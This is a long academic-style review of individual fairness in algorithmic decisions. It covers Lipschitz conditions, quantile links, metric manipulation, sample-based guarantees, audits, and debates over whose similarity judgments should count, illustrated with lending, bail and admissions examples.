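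Making S's distribution match T's means moving 80% of S from the low-credit cluster to the high-credit one, at a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. This is the largest possible gap between the groups, and a lender reaches it by showing a better loan only to the high-credit cluster, so that 90% of T and 10% of S see it. The metric already acts like two equivalence classes whose members must be treated identically, so replacing it with those classes would change nothing. Allowing a tolerance of 0.1 within each class would raise the largest possible gap to 0.82.

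The gap could be defended because people who are more likely to repay get the better offer. But Dwork and colleagues point out that a lender hostile to S could replace the low-credit cluster's reasonable offer with an insulting one, designed to drive customers away. The lender would lose 90% of S and only 10% of T while treating everyone in each cluster the same.

Simply adding statistical parity to the Lipschitz condition doesn't work well either. Suppose all of S were in the low-credit cluster. Parity would require the lender to treat T, on average, like S, and the Lipschitz condition would require it to treat T's low-credit members like S too. The lender could then do little except give everyone nearly the same chances.

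Dwork and colleagues offer two solutions, which they describe as fair affirmative action. One is to require parity and relax the limits between members of different groups, but keep those within each group. They first assign each member of S to a mix of members of T, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T and the total distance is as small as possible. Members of S who are close to each other must get similar mixes. The lender then chooses a fair classifier for T alone, counting its losses on the members of S assigned to each person in T. Each member of S gets the average treatment of the people in her mix.

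In the example, the ten high-credit members of S are assigned to high-credit members of T. Each of the 90 low-credit members of S is assigned a mix, with 8/9 of the weight on high-credit members of T and 1/9 on low-credit ones. If the lender still shows the better loan only to T's high-credit members, the low-credit members of S have an 89% chance of seeing it, and the average chance in both groups is 90%. But the 90 low-credit members of T have no chance, though they are at distance 0 from the low-credit members of S. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the average size of such violations. Here the limit is 0.8, the full Earthmover distance, and the assignment reaches it.

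They prefer this to dropping the limits between the groups altogether, because a lender could then fill S's share with the group's least suitable members and create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The assignment prevents this by keeping people as close as possible to their counterparts. They also think relaxing these limits makes sense when distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them, which is often likely because people are hard to compare across groups.

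The other remedy is to adjust the metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest looking for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one but makes the Earthmover distance between the groups small, so that the Lipschitz condition itself produces approximate parity. One argument for affirmative action supports this remedy on the grounds that the old metric misses potential that people couldn't develop because they had less access to resources. On this view, the strongest members of S resemble the strongest members of T, even if their records look different. Parity under the new metric therefore requires no exception to equal treatment, whereas the first remedy openly makes one.

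### Equal ranks, equal treatment

The quantile links of Lahoti and colleagues, which join people from different groups who have the same rank in their own group, are a yes-or-no version of this adjusted metric. They also guarantee parity. If the groups are divided into tenths, each tenth contains the same share of S as of T, and every member of S in a tenth is linked to every member of T in it. If linked people must get the same treatment, everyone in a tenth has the same chance, so the two groups have the same average. If the chances of linked people may differ by up to γ, the groups' averages differ by at most γ within each tenth, and therefore overall.

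This derivation assumes that everyone has a rank, that ties don't make the shares unequal, and that the classifier treats every linked pair alike. Lahoti and colleagues' method doesn't enforce the last condition, so their experiments produced nearly equal rather than exactly equal rates.

The table uses Dwork and colleagues' example to compare exact links between tenths with the other rules. In each case, the lender shows the better loan to as many high-credit members of T as it can and to no low-credit members of T.

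| Chance of seeing the better loan | Low-credit S (90) | High-credit S (10) | Low-credit T (90) | High-credit T (810) | Average for S | Average for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Relaxed limits between groups | 89% each | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Links between equal tenths | 100% for 80 people, 0% for 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

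Both remedies achieve parity, but they treat the low-credit members of S differently. The original metric puts these 90 people at distance 0 from each other, so any ranking among them is arbitrary. The quantile links put ten of them in the bottom tenth, where they must be treated like T's low-credit members, while the assignment method gives all 90 the same chance. Even with a tolerance, quantile links protect pairs within a group less well than pairs across groups. Two members of S in the same tenth are connected only through a member of T, so their chances can differ by up to 2γ.

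Quantile links are stricter than parity alone, because a lender can't choose the best of T and the worst of S. But they assume that equal ranks mean equal merit. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their graph for the COMPAS data links people of the same rank "irrespective of their true risk", and call this an implicit anti-subordination assumption.

Xu and Strohmer distinguish between relative similarity, which depends on a person's position in her own group, and absolute similarity, which depends on her position among everybody. They find that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity cannot also satisfy the Lipschitz condition for individual fairness unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Such predictions can sometimes satisfy the threshold rule for individual fairness.

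They illustrate relative similarity with predictions of students' university grades. For equally large groups of men and women, the most accurate way to reach parity is to give the man and the woman at each percentile the average of their two predictions. If the man's prediction is always 0.4 grade points lower than the woman's, men's predictions rise by 0.2 and women's fall by 0.2. A man and a woman both originally predicted to get 3.4 now have predictions of 3.6 and 3.2. If distance is the difference between the original predictions, these two are at distance 0, so the adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition whatever the constant.

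A threshold rule can permit the full adjustment. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, students whose original predictions were less than 0.1 apart end up less than 0.5 apart, as the rule requires. If δ is 0.3, the university can make only half of the adjustment and has to leave a gap of 0.2 between the groups. Xu and Strohmer prove more generally that whenever δ is larger than ε, predictions can be moved at least part of the way towards parity. This is possible because the rule allows people who count as similar to be treated differently, and a difference of half a grade point could easily decide who gets into a graduate programme.

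### Can someone draw the lines to suit themselves?

Whoever chooses the links, borders or distances could choose them to harm a particular group. Räz (2023) shows in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that the formal condition does little to prevent this. Suppose the features include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a complete DNA sequence, and let the distance be 0 between identical records and 1 between different ones. Any two people are then at distance 1, and their chances of acceptance can't differ by more than 1. Every classifier therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition, including one that refuses everyone from a certain group.

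At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance 0 requires treating everyone the same. Yes-or-no judgments also range from allowing any treatment, when the judge calls no pair of people similar, to requiring the same treatment for everyone, when the judge calls every pair similar and similar people must be treated exactly alike.

Basing similarity on the true outcome doesn't solve this. Räz considers a rule that requires the same predictions for people with exactly the same probability of each true outcome, such as repaying a loan or defaulting. Whether two people are similar then has an objective yes-or-no answer. But if the data is detailed enough to distinguish a repayment chance of 0.9012 from one of 0.9013, hardly any two people count as similar, and the rule again restricts almost nothing.

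Räz also shows that someone can manipulate a classifier without changing the metric. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another have a score of 0.5, and everyone else has 0.3. A manipulator moves everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.5 down to 0.4. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so the new scores are as individually fair as the old ones. But the average score falls by 0.06 in the first group and by 0.02 in the second.

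A "folding map" goes further and reverses part of the ranking. It can leave a score of 0.5 unchanged, move 0.55 to 0.45 and 0.6 to 0.4, and lower every score above 0.6 by 0.2. Again, no gap between two people's scores grows, but the person who had 0.6 now ranks below the person who had 0.5. These tricks can target a group only if its scores are concentrated in a certain range. Räz notes that they also hurt anyone else in that range, which may deter a manipulator who wants to spare the other groups.

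Links between similar people don't prevent folding or squeezing, because the links only limit gaps between scores and neither trick widens a gap. The ordered rules of Jung and colleagues can catch folding. If a stakeholder says that the person with 0.6 must do at least as well as the person with 0.5, reversing them by 0.1 breaks the rule whenever γ is below 0.1. This fits Räz's recommendation that a fairness standard should sometimes preserve people's order as well as their distances. Ordered rules don't catch squeezing, because it keeps people in the same order. Räz therefore recommends combining individual fairness with a measure of fairness between groups, which would detect the unequal fall in averages.

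Defenders of individual fairness can reply that it depends on a metric by design, because choosing the metric in public forces people to make their view of fairness explicit. Räz grants that this has some merit, but doesn't see why people should have to express that view through distances rather than other requirements.

The reply is strong against the metric based on fingerprints. A regulator who published that metric would be announcing that no two people are comparable, and anyone could object. The reply is weaker for fairness graphs, because a missing link may mean only that nobody was asked about that pair. The 43 students in Jung and colleagues' study judged at most 2,150 of the roughly 17 million possible pairs among the 5,829 defendants. A graph can therefore leave nearly every pair unprotected without anyone having claimed that the people in those pairs are different.

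## Does the guarantee reach people whom nobody compared?

The original Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people, including people who haven't applied yet, but judges can compare only a few pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) say in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that no method can guarantee the condition for all pairs from a sample of distances without assuming something about the metric.

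Suppose a judge puts Gina and Hal 0.6 apart, and the lender gives Gina an 80% chance of a loan and Hal 20%. Then Ivy applies, and nobody has compared her with anyone. Her chance must be 80% if she is at distance 0 from Gina, and 20% if she is at distance 0 from Hal. Both cases are consistent with the judge's answer, even if distances obey the triangle inequality, and no single chance is right in both. The lender could have avoided this risk only by giving Gina and Hal the same chance. The same argument applies to any two earlier applicants, so the only rule certain to be fair to newcomers gives everyone the same chance.

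Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that even when the whole metric is known, a classifier can satisfy the condition for everyone in its training data and still discriminate against a small group missing from that data. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time.

Rothblum and Yona also show that requiring fairness for all pairs can make learning impractical. In their construction, one metric puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so any treatment is allowed. Another puts each person who should get a yes at distance 0 from a hidden match who should get a no. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. A learner that must never be unfair therefore has to allow for hidden matches, and does little better than guessing. They admit that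 these metrics are "arguably contrived", but the result rules out a fast method that works for every metric.

### Fair for most pairs

Rothblum and Yona's alternative, approximate metric-fairness, allows a small share of exceptions. Let p(x) be x's chance of a good outcome. For two people x and y drawn at random from the population, the probability that

|p(x) − p(y)| > d(x, y) + σ

must be at most β. With σ at 0.05 and β at 0.01, at least 99% of pairs must have chances that differ by no more than their distance plus five percentage points.

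The lender checks this on a random sample, and Rothblum and Yona prove that the result approximately carries over to the population. Suppose the lender can accept an increase of ε₁ in β and ε₂ in σ. The sample must then contain on the order of

r² ln(1/δ)/(ε₁²ε₂²)

people, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and r measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.05, dividing by ε₁²ε₂² means multiplying by 160,000. Halving both errors takes 16 times as many people.

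Rothblum and Yona assume that the lender knows the metric for everyone, but their check pairs up the sample so that each person is in at most one pair. A sample of 1,001 people therefore requires only 500 distances instead of 500,500. An expert might be able to supply those without knowing the rest of the metric, though a sample of 160,000 people would still require 80,000 numerical answers.

Ivy could claim nothing for herself under this rule, because Rothblum and Yona say that the guarantee no longer covers any single individual. But the rule does limit how many people can have a serious complaint. If β is 1%, the lender can treat at most 10% of people unfairly compared with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% unfairly compared with more than half. The same holds for any two percentages whose product is at least β. This protects any sufficiently large group, even one nobody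 thought of in advance.

### Fair on average across chosen sets

Kim and colleagues don't assume that the lender knows the metric. Their rule, metric multifairness, starts with a collection of sets of pairs. One set might contain every pair made up of a nurse and a teacher. For each set, the average difference in chances may exceed the average distance by at most a small error, τ.

The lender needs numerical distances for a random sample of pairs. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of answers is

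log(number of sets)/(share of pairs in the smallest set × τ²).

This is about 140,000 answers when τ is 0.1 and there are a million sets, each containing at least 1% of all pairs. Having a trillion sets would only double the number of answers, but allowing sets as small as 0.1% of pairs would multiply it by ten. The metric can be arbitrarily complicated and can depend on facts that the lender never sees.

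The answers can also be noisy, as long as they are right on average. In principle, this allows yes-or-no judgments to replace numerical ones. Suppose "different" counts as 1 and "alike" as 0. If 30% of judges would call two applicants different, a randomly chosen judge's answer averages 0.3, so the metric would be the share of judges who see a difference. Kim and colleagues don't propose this, and a regulator would still have to justify using that share to limit how differently the two applicants can be treated.

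The strength of the guarantee depends on the sets. Kim and colleagues warn about sets based only on broad groups, such as races. Suppose 80% of group P and 30% of group Q are creditworthy, and the metric puts two people at distance 0 if they are equally creditworthy and 1 if not. The average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is then 0.62. If a lender gave everyone in P a 62% chance of a loan and refused everyone in Q, the average difference in treatment would also be 0.62, so the lender would pass the test while preferring uncreditworthy people from P to creditworthy people from Q.

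Adding the set of pairs that join creditworthy members of P to creditworthy members of Q exposes the lender, because the average distance in that set is 0. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using every sufficiently large set that a short decision tree or other simple computation can pick out. They prove that the number of answers must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, or the predictions become nearly useless, so no method can protect every large set using a small fixed sample.

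Multifairness protects some individual pairs. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average difference in chances is at most 0.05, so at most half the pairs in the set can differ by more than 0.1, and at most a quarter by more than 0.2. But Ivy can't tell whether her pairs are among those with small differences.

### From a questionnaire to a population

Jung and colleagues, who train classifiers directly on stakeholders' rules about pairs, prove a similar result without a metric. They draw n people at random, then m random pairs of those people, and ask the stakeholders about each pair. If both samples are large enough, the average violation (beyond the tolerance γ) on the judged pairs is close to the average over all pairs in the population. A lender that stays within its limit for violations on the judged pairs will therefore roughly stay within it across the population,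 including people whom nobody compared.

The required sample sizes grow slightly faster than linearly with the complexity of the classifiers. Once the samples are large enough, the probability of failure falls exponentially. But for a linear rule with nine features, the theorem's formula puts "large enough" at about 6.5 billion people and 175 million pairs to get within 0.1 of the true average. The study with 43 students used far smaller samples.

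These figures are for the worst case, and much smaller samples might well be enough in practice. The figures are so large partly because the theorem covers every classifier that training might choose. Testing one finished classifier is far easier. By a standard statistical bound, about 185 pairs, each of two new people, are enough to estimate its average violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Jung and colleagues didn't run such a test.

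### What an average can hide

Suppose Ivy is one of 1,000 applicants whom every judge considers exactly alike, and the lender approves everyone except her. She belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%. The violation is 1 in each of her pairs and 0 in the others, so the average is only 0.002. Under Jung and colleagues' rules, which count each pair twice, once in each direction, the average is 0.001, because the lender breaks only the rules that require Ivy to be treated at least as well as another applicant.

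The lender could refuse five people and still satisfy Rothblum and Yona's condition with β at 1%, because the refusals would affect 4,975 pairs, just under 1% of all pairs. If the lender only knows that its average violation over all pairs is below 0.1, it could be refusing 52 people for no reason.

A random sample is also unlikely to reveal the problem, since 1,000 random pairs would include Ivy only about twice. Multifairness could catch it if the collection had a suitable set. For example, a set could pair each of five people with records like Ivy's, including Ivy, with each of the other 995 applicants, which makes about 1% of all pairs. If the lender refuses only Ivy, the average difference in that set is about 0.2, which is too high when the distances are 0 and τ is 0.1. But among a million applicants, a similar set with 1% of all pairs would include about 5,000 people with records like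 hers, and refusing one of them would barely change the average.

Rothblum and Yona accept this limitation. They think protecting every group that isn't too small is attractive in some settings and problematic in others. I think lending and bail are among the problematic settings, because a refused applicant wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, and she can't learn that from an average over other people's pairs. If she complains, a judge could at least compare her with some of the people the lender approved.

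### Extending similarity through the record

Learned metrics reach newcomers differently. Olson and colleagues' method produces a distance for any two records, so a limit would apply between Ivy and every other applicant as soon as she applied. Lahoti and colleagues' method can also compute her new description from her record. Salganik and colleagues use such descriptions to predict which people are similar.

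All three methods assume that the recorded features contain the information needed to judge who is similar. Olson and colleagues couldn't test this assumption with simulated answers. Kim and colleagues' metric, by contrast, may depend on a sensitive attribute or some other fact that the regulator knows and the lender doesn't.

A regulator could test the assumption by asking judges about new pairs and comparing their answers with the learned distances. But because of the sampling problem, the regulator would learn only how often the metric is wrong, or by how much on average, and could miss large errors for a few unusual applicants. Multifairness avoids the assumption but gives Ivy no limit, whereas a learned metric gives her a definite limit that may be wrong for her.

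### Certificates and audits since 2025

Some recent work guarantees fairness for everyone by using a much simpler definition of similarity. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, count two people as similar only if they differ only in sensitive attributes, such as race or gender. A fair classifier must give them the same result for every possible combination of the other features, even if no real person has that combination. They report that an earlier attempt to verify 25 classifiers against this standard found 19 unfair, left 6 undecided and confirmed none as fair.

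Zhang and Sun therefore start with a neural network that a verifier has proved fair. This proof is easy to get while the network is still inaccurate. During training they randomly change the sensitive attributes, with probabilities chosen so that each update should preserve fairness on average. This approach needs no judges and covers all newcomers.

But the standard is weak. A classifier that never receives the sensitive attributes satisfies it automatically, even if it uses a person's address as a substitute for race. The standard also allows a classifier to treat a talented engineer from one culture worse than an equally talented financier from another, because their records differ in more than culture.

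Auditors who lack a metric often compare each person with her nearest neighbours in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that the result of such an audit can change even when the model's predictions stay the same. Small errors in the data, or a different way of scaling it, can change who counts as a person's nearest neighbours. If the audit score averages how closely five neighbours' predictions match hers, replacing one neighbour can change the score by up to 0.2.

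Maity proves that a person's neighbours stay the same if the gap between her furthest neighbour and the nearest non-neighbour is more than four times the largest change to any record. If her furthest neighbour is at a distance of 0.30 and the nearest non-neighbour is at 0.34, her neighbours stay the same as long as every record moves by less than 0.01. This stability makes the audit more reliable but not necessarily more relevant, because a stable audit will repeat the same mistake if the features miss what matters for the task.

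Shah deals more directly with judgments that are still incomplete. The method finds how far the existing scores of a fixed list of people must move to satisfy the judges. For each pair, it collects repeated yes-or-no answers and calculates a confidence interval for the share of yeses. If the whole interval is at or above one half, the pair certainly needs protection. If only part of the interval is at or above one half, the pair possibly needs protection.

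Suppose the lender is willing to move each score by up to 0.1. If that is enough to protect every pair that might need protection, the lender can adjust the scores and stop questioning the judges. If it isn't enough even for the pairs that certainly need protection, no adjustment of that size will work. Otherwise, the judges have to answer more questions. The lender can therefore sometimes get a guarantee for each protected pair, at the chosen confidence level, before the judges have settled every case.

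Protecting every pair that might be similar can require much larger changes to people's scores. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the scores of similar people may differ by at most 0.05. The judges' answers are consistent with two standards. Either the first two people are similar and so are the third and fourth, or the second and third are similar and so are the last two. The lender can satisfy either standard alone by moving scores by 0.1. To satisfy both, it has to fit all five scores into a range of 0.2, which means moving some of them by 0.4.

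With n people, this caution can multiply the necessary movement by up to n − 1. Asking more questions can reduce the extra movement by ruling out one of the standards. The guarantee still covers only the people on the list, so when Ivy applies, the judges have to ask about her before it can cover her.

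## Whose judgments should count, and can they be trusted?

Easier questions are less work for the judges, but somebody still has to choose the judges, and a lender that follows their answers will also follow their mistakes. Besides arguing that some values have no common measure, Fleisher objects that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness, that human judges pass on their biases, and that nobody can say who is similar without first deciding what is fair. These three objections to individual fairness apply to yes-or-no judgments as much as to numerical ones.

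### Equal treatment that is still bad

An admissions system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly. Fleisher also imagines an individually fair system for scoring defendants, whose makers then raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount. If this lowers each defendant's chance of release by 20 percentage points, the differences between their chances stay the same, so the system still satisfies the Lipschitz condition. He thinks both the rejected applicants who could have succeeded and all the defendants can rightly complain of unfairness.

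A defender of individual fairness could answer that this treatment is wrong but not unfair. Morgenbesser reportedly said the same of police who hit everyone. Fleisher disagrees, partly because many accounts of fairness require that an institution be able to justify its treatment of each person. He adds that even if "unfair" is the wrong word, individual fairness permits clearly wrong decisions, so satisfying it doesn't show that a system is acceptable.

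The objection matters more for some decisions than for others. A lender that refuses everyone has no business left, so it has a financial reason to approve more applicants. A court that detains everyone may face less pressure to release people, because the public hears about crimes committed after release but rarely about detainees who would have committed none.

### Bias that doesn't average out

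Ilvento requires an arbiter without explicit biases. But Fleisher points to decades of psychological research on biases that people don't notice in themselves. Some philosophers and psychologists think the participants in this research are aware of their prejudice and hide it. Fleisher replies that hidden prejudice would distort a metric just as badly.

Lahoti and colleagues say that combining many people's answers can help, and it does help with random errors. But if a shared bias makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose two applicants from different groups deserve the same treatment, but such a bias leaves each judge with only a 40% chance of saying so. If the judges answer independently, the majority of a group of nine gives the right answer 27% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 does so only about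 2% of the time.

Lahoti and colleagues averaged residents' ratings for the crime data. Those ratings may share a bias of this kind, and collecting more ratings from the same residents wouldn't correct it.

Bias is also hard to spot in a fairness graph. If judges are reluctant to see people from different groups as alike, the graph has too few links between the groups, but it doesn't show why a link is missing. Fleisher therefore recommends combining individual fairness with group measures, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the totals. This is sensible, but a gap between two groups' approval rates indicates bias only if it has certain causes.

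He notes that moral philosophers also rely on intuitions that may be biased. Their usual method is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A regulator could use this method by asking judges for their reasons, looking for conflicts between the reasons and the verdicts, and showing the judges the difficult pairs again.

### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

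The last of the three objections returns to the two universities described earlier, whose opposite uses of race can both count as individually fair. Only a moral judgment can distinguish the good metric from the bad one, so Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness. At best, similar treatment is a necessary condition for fairness, and necessary conditions can be uninformative. His example is that being born on Earth is necessary for getting into college.

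Lawyers had this argument decades earlier, when Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* sets out Westen's reasoning before criticising it. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, because no two people are. If it means alike in at least one respect, everyone must get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in some respect that matters morally, and it takes a moral standard to decide which respects matter.

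Westen then argues that the standard makes the principle of equality superfluous. Suppose a bank's rule is to lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It should lend to two applicants at 85% because each meets the rule, and comparing them adds nothing.

Burton replies that applying a rule also requires comparisons. The US Constitution protects "freedom of speech", but those words don't settle whether they protect hanging the governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether this is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like hanging a person. If relying on outside judgments makes equality empty, it makes rules empty too, and he thinks giving up both would be absurd. This reply supports asking people to judge particular pairs, since they may recognise that two cases are alike before anyone has written a rule that covers them.

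The claim that equality is superfluous also doesn't fit individual fairness well. Unlike the bank's rule, a similarity metric doesn't determine how to treat each applicant. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances could be 90% and 80% or 10% and 0%. The metric limits the difference between their chances, which no rule about either applicant alone can do. But the other half of the argument holds, because somebody must first decide which similarities matter. Dwork and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they wanted society to agree on the metric.

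Fleisher considers a more modest defence, in which the metric encodes moral judgments people have already made and the Lipschitz condition identifies decisions that conflict with them. He calls this promising, at least for tasks where a coherent metric exists. Individual fairness would then be a way to apply an existing standard consistently.

Supporters can add that publishing the standard lets people challenge it. If a university announces that it treats a score of 1250 from some applicants like a score of 1400 from others, critics know what to dispute. This works less well for a fairness graph, which contains verdicts without reasons. Someone who reads that a recruiter considers two researchers equally deserving can't tell whether the recruiter allowed for their different fields or just liked their references. Judges would have to record their reasons too for people to be able to challenge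 their verdicts as fully.

### Judging people by their records

Besides a moral standard, judges need some view of what a person's record means. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the "construct space") from the features that are measured (the "observed space"). A college may care about grit, or perseverance towards a goal, but have only a score from a survey in which students describe themselves. A parole board may care about how willing a prisoner is to take risks, but see only the prisoner's age. Two people can be close together in one space and far apart in the other.

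Fairness concerns people's true qualities, which nobody can observe, so a decision-maker needs an assumption about how those qualities relate to the record. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under the first, "what you see is what you get", distances in the record nearly match the true distances. If the recorded distances are never off by more than 0.02, a lender that obeys the Lipschitz condition on them gives two equally qualified applicants chances of a loan at most two percentage points apart.

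The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that different groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. If so, large differences between the groups' records must come from structural bias, which distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. A credit score that underrates everyone in one group by 55 points is an extreme case, because it leaves the distances within that group unchanged. Friedler and colleagues argue that under structural bias, no method can guarantee that people with similar true qualities get similar treatment. They ask researchers to state which assumption they are making.

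Yes-or-no questions don't remove the need for an assumption. A judge who sees two defendants with three arrests each and calls them similar assumes that three arrests mean the same thing for both men. Mayson, the former public defender in New Orleans, knew that they didn't. Someone with her knowledge needs neither general assumption, because she can say how a record relates to a person, at least in the city she knows. Friedler and colleagues allow for this. They say the true metric can't be known unless the first assumption holds or someone supplies the relationship between records and true qualities.

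### Does fairness to individuals conflict with fairness to groups?

Friedler and colleagues link individual fairness to the first assumption and group fairness to the second. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that either kind of fairness can go with either assumption.

Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points. It could require equal acceptance rates for groups A and B, or it could keep individual fairness and adjust the metric so that an applicant from A with 1500 counts as similar to one from B with 1600. If the college thinks the score gap comes from free choices, it could use the unadjusted metric, or it could choose a group measure that does not correct for the gap. One such measure is equal calibration, which requires predictions to be equally reliable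 for both groups. For example, among applicants with a predicted 70% chance of graduating, about 70% in each group should graduate.

Binns therefore sees the real conflict as one between two views of why groups differ. His lending example shows that the complaint that often motivates individual fairness can still arise under it. If bank clerks used to be more lenient about men's late payments than women's, a metric adjusted for this would treat some women with worse records as similar to men with better ones. A man who is refused could then complain that a less qualified woman got his loan, just as he could under statistical parity.

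In practice, the adjusted metric and parity agree only if the adjustment accounts for the whole gap. If A's average score is 150 points lower and the college attributes 100 of those points to adversity, a gap of 50 remains. A college that admits people by their adjusted scores would then accept a smaller share of A, while parity would require equal shares. Binns concentrates on cases where the gap is due mostly to injustice or mostly to choice, but a panel of judges could easily attribute it to a more even mix of the two.

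He also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals. Everyone with the same recorded features still gets the same result, so the method generalises about people much as group rules do, but with smaller groups. An applicant who wants the college to consider her particular circumstances needs somebody who can consider facts that are not in the record.

### Are rankings within a group less biased?

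When groups are hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues ask for the people within each group to be ranked separately, then link people of equal rank across groups. They say rankings within a group are less prone to group-based bias, but offer no evidence for this. Their experiment on the COMPAS data couldn't test the claim, because the rankings came from COMPAS scores and not from human judgments.

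If a judge marks down every minority applicant by ten points, their order relative to one another stays the same, so ranking them only within the group removes the bias. But bias often affects some members of a group more than others. A judge may mark down only the applicants with a strong accent, or rank the women in the group too low. If the police patrol some black neighbourhoods more heavily than others, arrest records make defendants from those neighbourhoods look worse than other black defendants, and ranking black defendants by their arrests keeps that error.

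Linking the rankings then requires assuming that the groups are equal. If a single number, such as the chance of repaying, measures true merit, the Earthmover distance between two groups of the same size is the average gap between people of equal rank. In the earlier example with two borrowers in each group, that distance was 0.25, so linking equal ranks would make the lender treat people alike even though their chances of repaying differ by 0.25 on average. The links match people of similar merit only if this distance is small, and Friedler and colleagues define "we're all equal" as the distance being small.

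They also allow another reading of the assumption. The groups may really differ today, but for reasons outside people's control, so the decision should treat them as equal. This reading fits the COMPAS links better, since Lahoti and colleagues apply them regardless of the defendants' true risk. The links then express a moral position, which better measurements of risk wouldn't refute.

Whether people with equal ranks are comparable also depends on who enters each group. Suppose the police arrest many black people over trivial matters. The black defendants will then include many low-risk people, and the one in the middle of their ranking may be less dangerous than the one in the middle of the white defendants' ranking. Linking the two would make the black defendant look riskier than he is, so a method meant to counter discrimination could preserve some of it.

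### Should similarity take account of race, sex and age?

In a 2025 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out which demographic features a similarity function should use by asking people to judge pairs of defendants, one labeled "low-risk" and the other "high-risk". They reason that if a function is good, people should object when two defendants it rates as very similar get opposite labels. Each time a participant calls the opposite labels fair, that counts against the function.

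The researchers chose 14 closely matched pairs from about 25,000 defendants in Maryland court records. A model had predicted whether each defendant would be arrested for a violent offence within a year. The 234 participants, recruited online, were in the United States and had a bachelor's degree. Each judged all 14 pairs. One group saw only four facts about each defendant's current charge and criminal history, and the other groups also saw one demographic feature.

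| Feature added | Verdicts | Opposite labels called fair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 854 | 54.0% |
| Race | 798 | 55.9% |
| Sex | 784 | 54.2% |
| Age | 840 | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The largest, between age and no added feature, had a p-value of 0.06 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.38 after.

The participants' optional written reasons were more revealing. In 62% of the 66 reasons that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the different labels, often arguing that a younger person may be less mature or has more years left to commit crimes. In 11 of the 13 that mentioned race, they called the labels unfair and gave race no weight. Asked separately what a risk model should use, 35.5% of participants accepted age, 17.5% sex and 6% race.

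Nguyen and colleagues conclude that age and sex should count towards similarity but race should not. The verdicts don't support this distinction, because none of the three features had a clear effect. The distinction comes mainly from law and policy. American courts scrutinise official distinctions by race most strictly and those by age least. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that age and sex help to predict violence. They acknowledge that race correlates with some factors related to violence, but suggest that this reflects historical discrimination and should not count. They may well be right, but this is the kind of prior moral judgment that Fleisher says the method can't avoid.

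Another weakness of the design is that all the participants judged the same 14 pairs, whatever features they saw. A similarity function that used race would have matched different people. The experiment therefore shows whether seeing a defendant's race changes people's verdicts, but not whether a function that uses race finds worse matches.

The best argument for ignoring race is that a similarity function that counts it could hide discrimination. Suppose two defendants are identical except that one is black and labelled high-risk, while the other is white and labelled low-risk. If race adds to the distance between them, the function may no longer count them as similar, and a test for unfairness would miss the case. But a function that ignores race also treats three arrests in New Orleans as equally serious for a black man and a white man. The ordered rules of Jung and colleagues could deal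 with both problems. A judge could require that the black defendant be treated at least as well as a white defendant with the same record, without requiring the reverse, which a plain yes-or-no judgment can't express.

### Choosing the judges

Experts are the best source on what a record means. A recruiter who knows two research fields can interpret a count of 1,100 citations in each, and most people can't. But this knowledge gives the recruiter no special authority on moral questions, such as which disadvantages a university should correct for. Experts may also have absorbed their institutions' habits, as the admissions committee did at the first of Fleisher's two universities.

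The people affected by a decision often know facts that no record contains, such as how hard it is for a family to pay for another attempt at the SAT. They also have a stake in the result. A regulator could stop them from judging pairs that include themselves, but not from favouring people like themselves, as the residents who rated their own neighbourhoods may have done.

Jurors might be a good compromise, because they are ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. The former jurors in the study by Wang and colleagues did neither, so their disagreement about bail doesn't show what a jury would conclude after a discussion. A regulator could select a panel by lot and have it question experts and affected people before judging any pairs. This would cost far more per answer than an online survey, so the panel could judge fewer pairs.

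Members of the public are easy to recruit in large numbers, and they can claim to speak for society, whose agreement Dwork and colleagues wanted, though that claim depends on who is sampled. Nguyen and colleagues excluded everyone without a bachelor's degree and paid a bonus for verdicts that matched "common sense", which may have discouraged unusual views. Random selection can also miss the people with the most at stake. If a minority makes up 10% of the public, a random panel of nine will include no one from that minority 39% of the time. Reserving places for the minority would fix this, but someone would have to decide which groups get reserved places.

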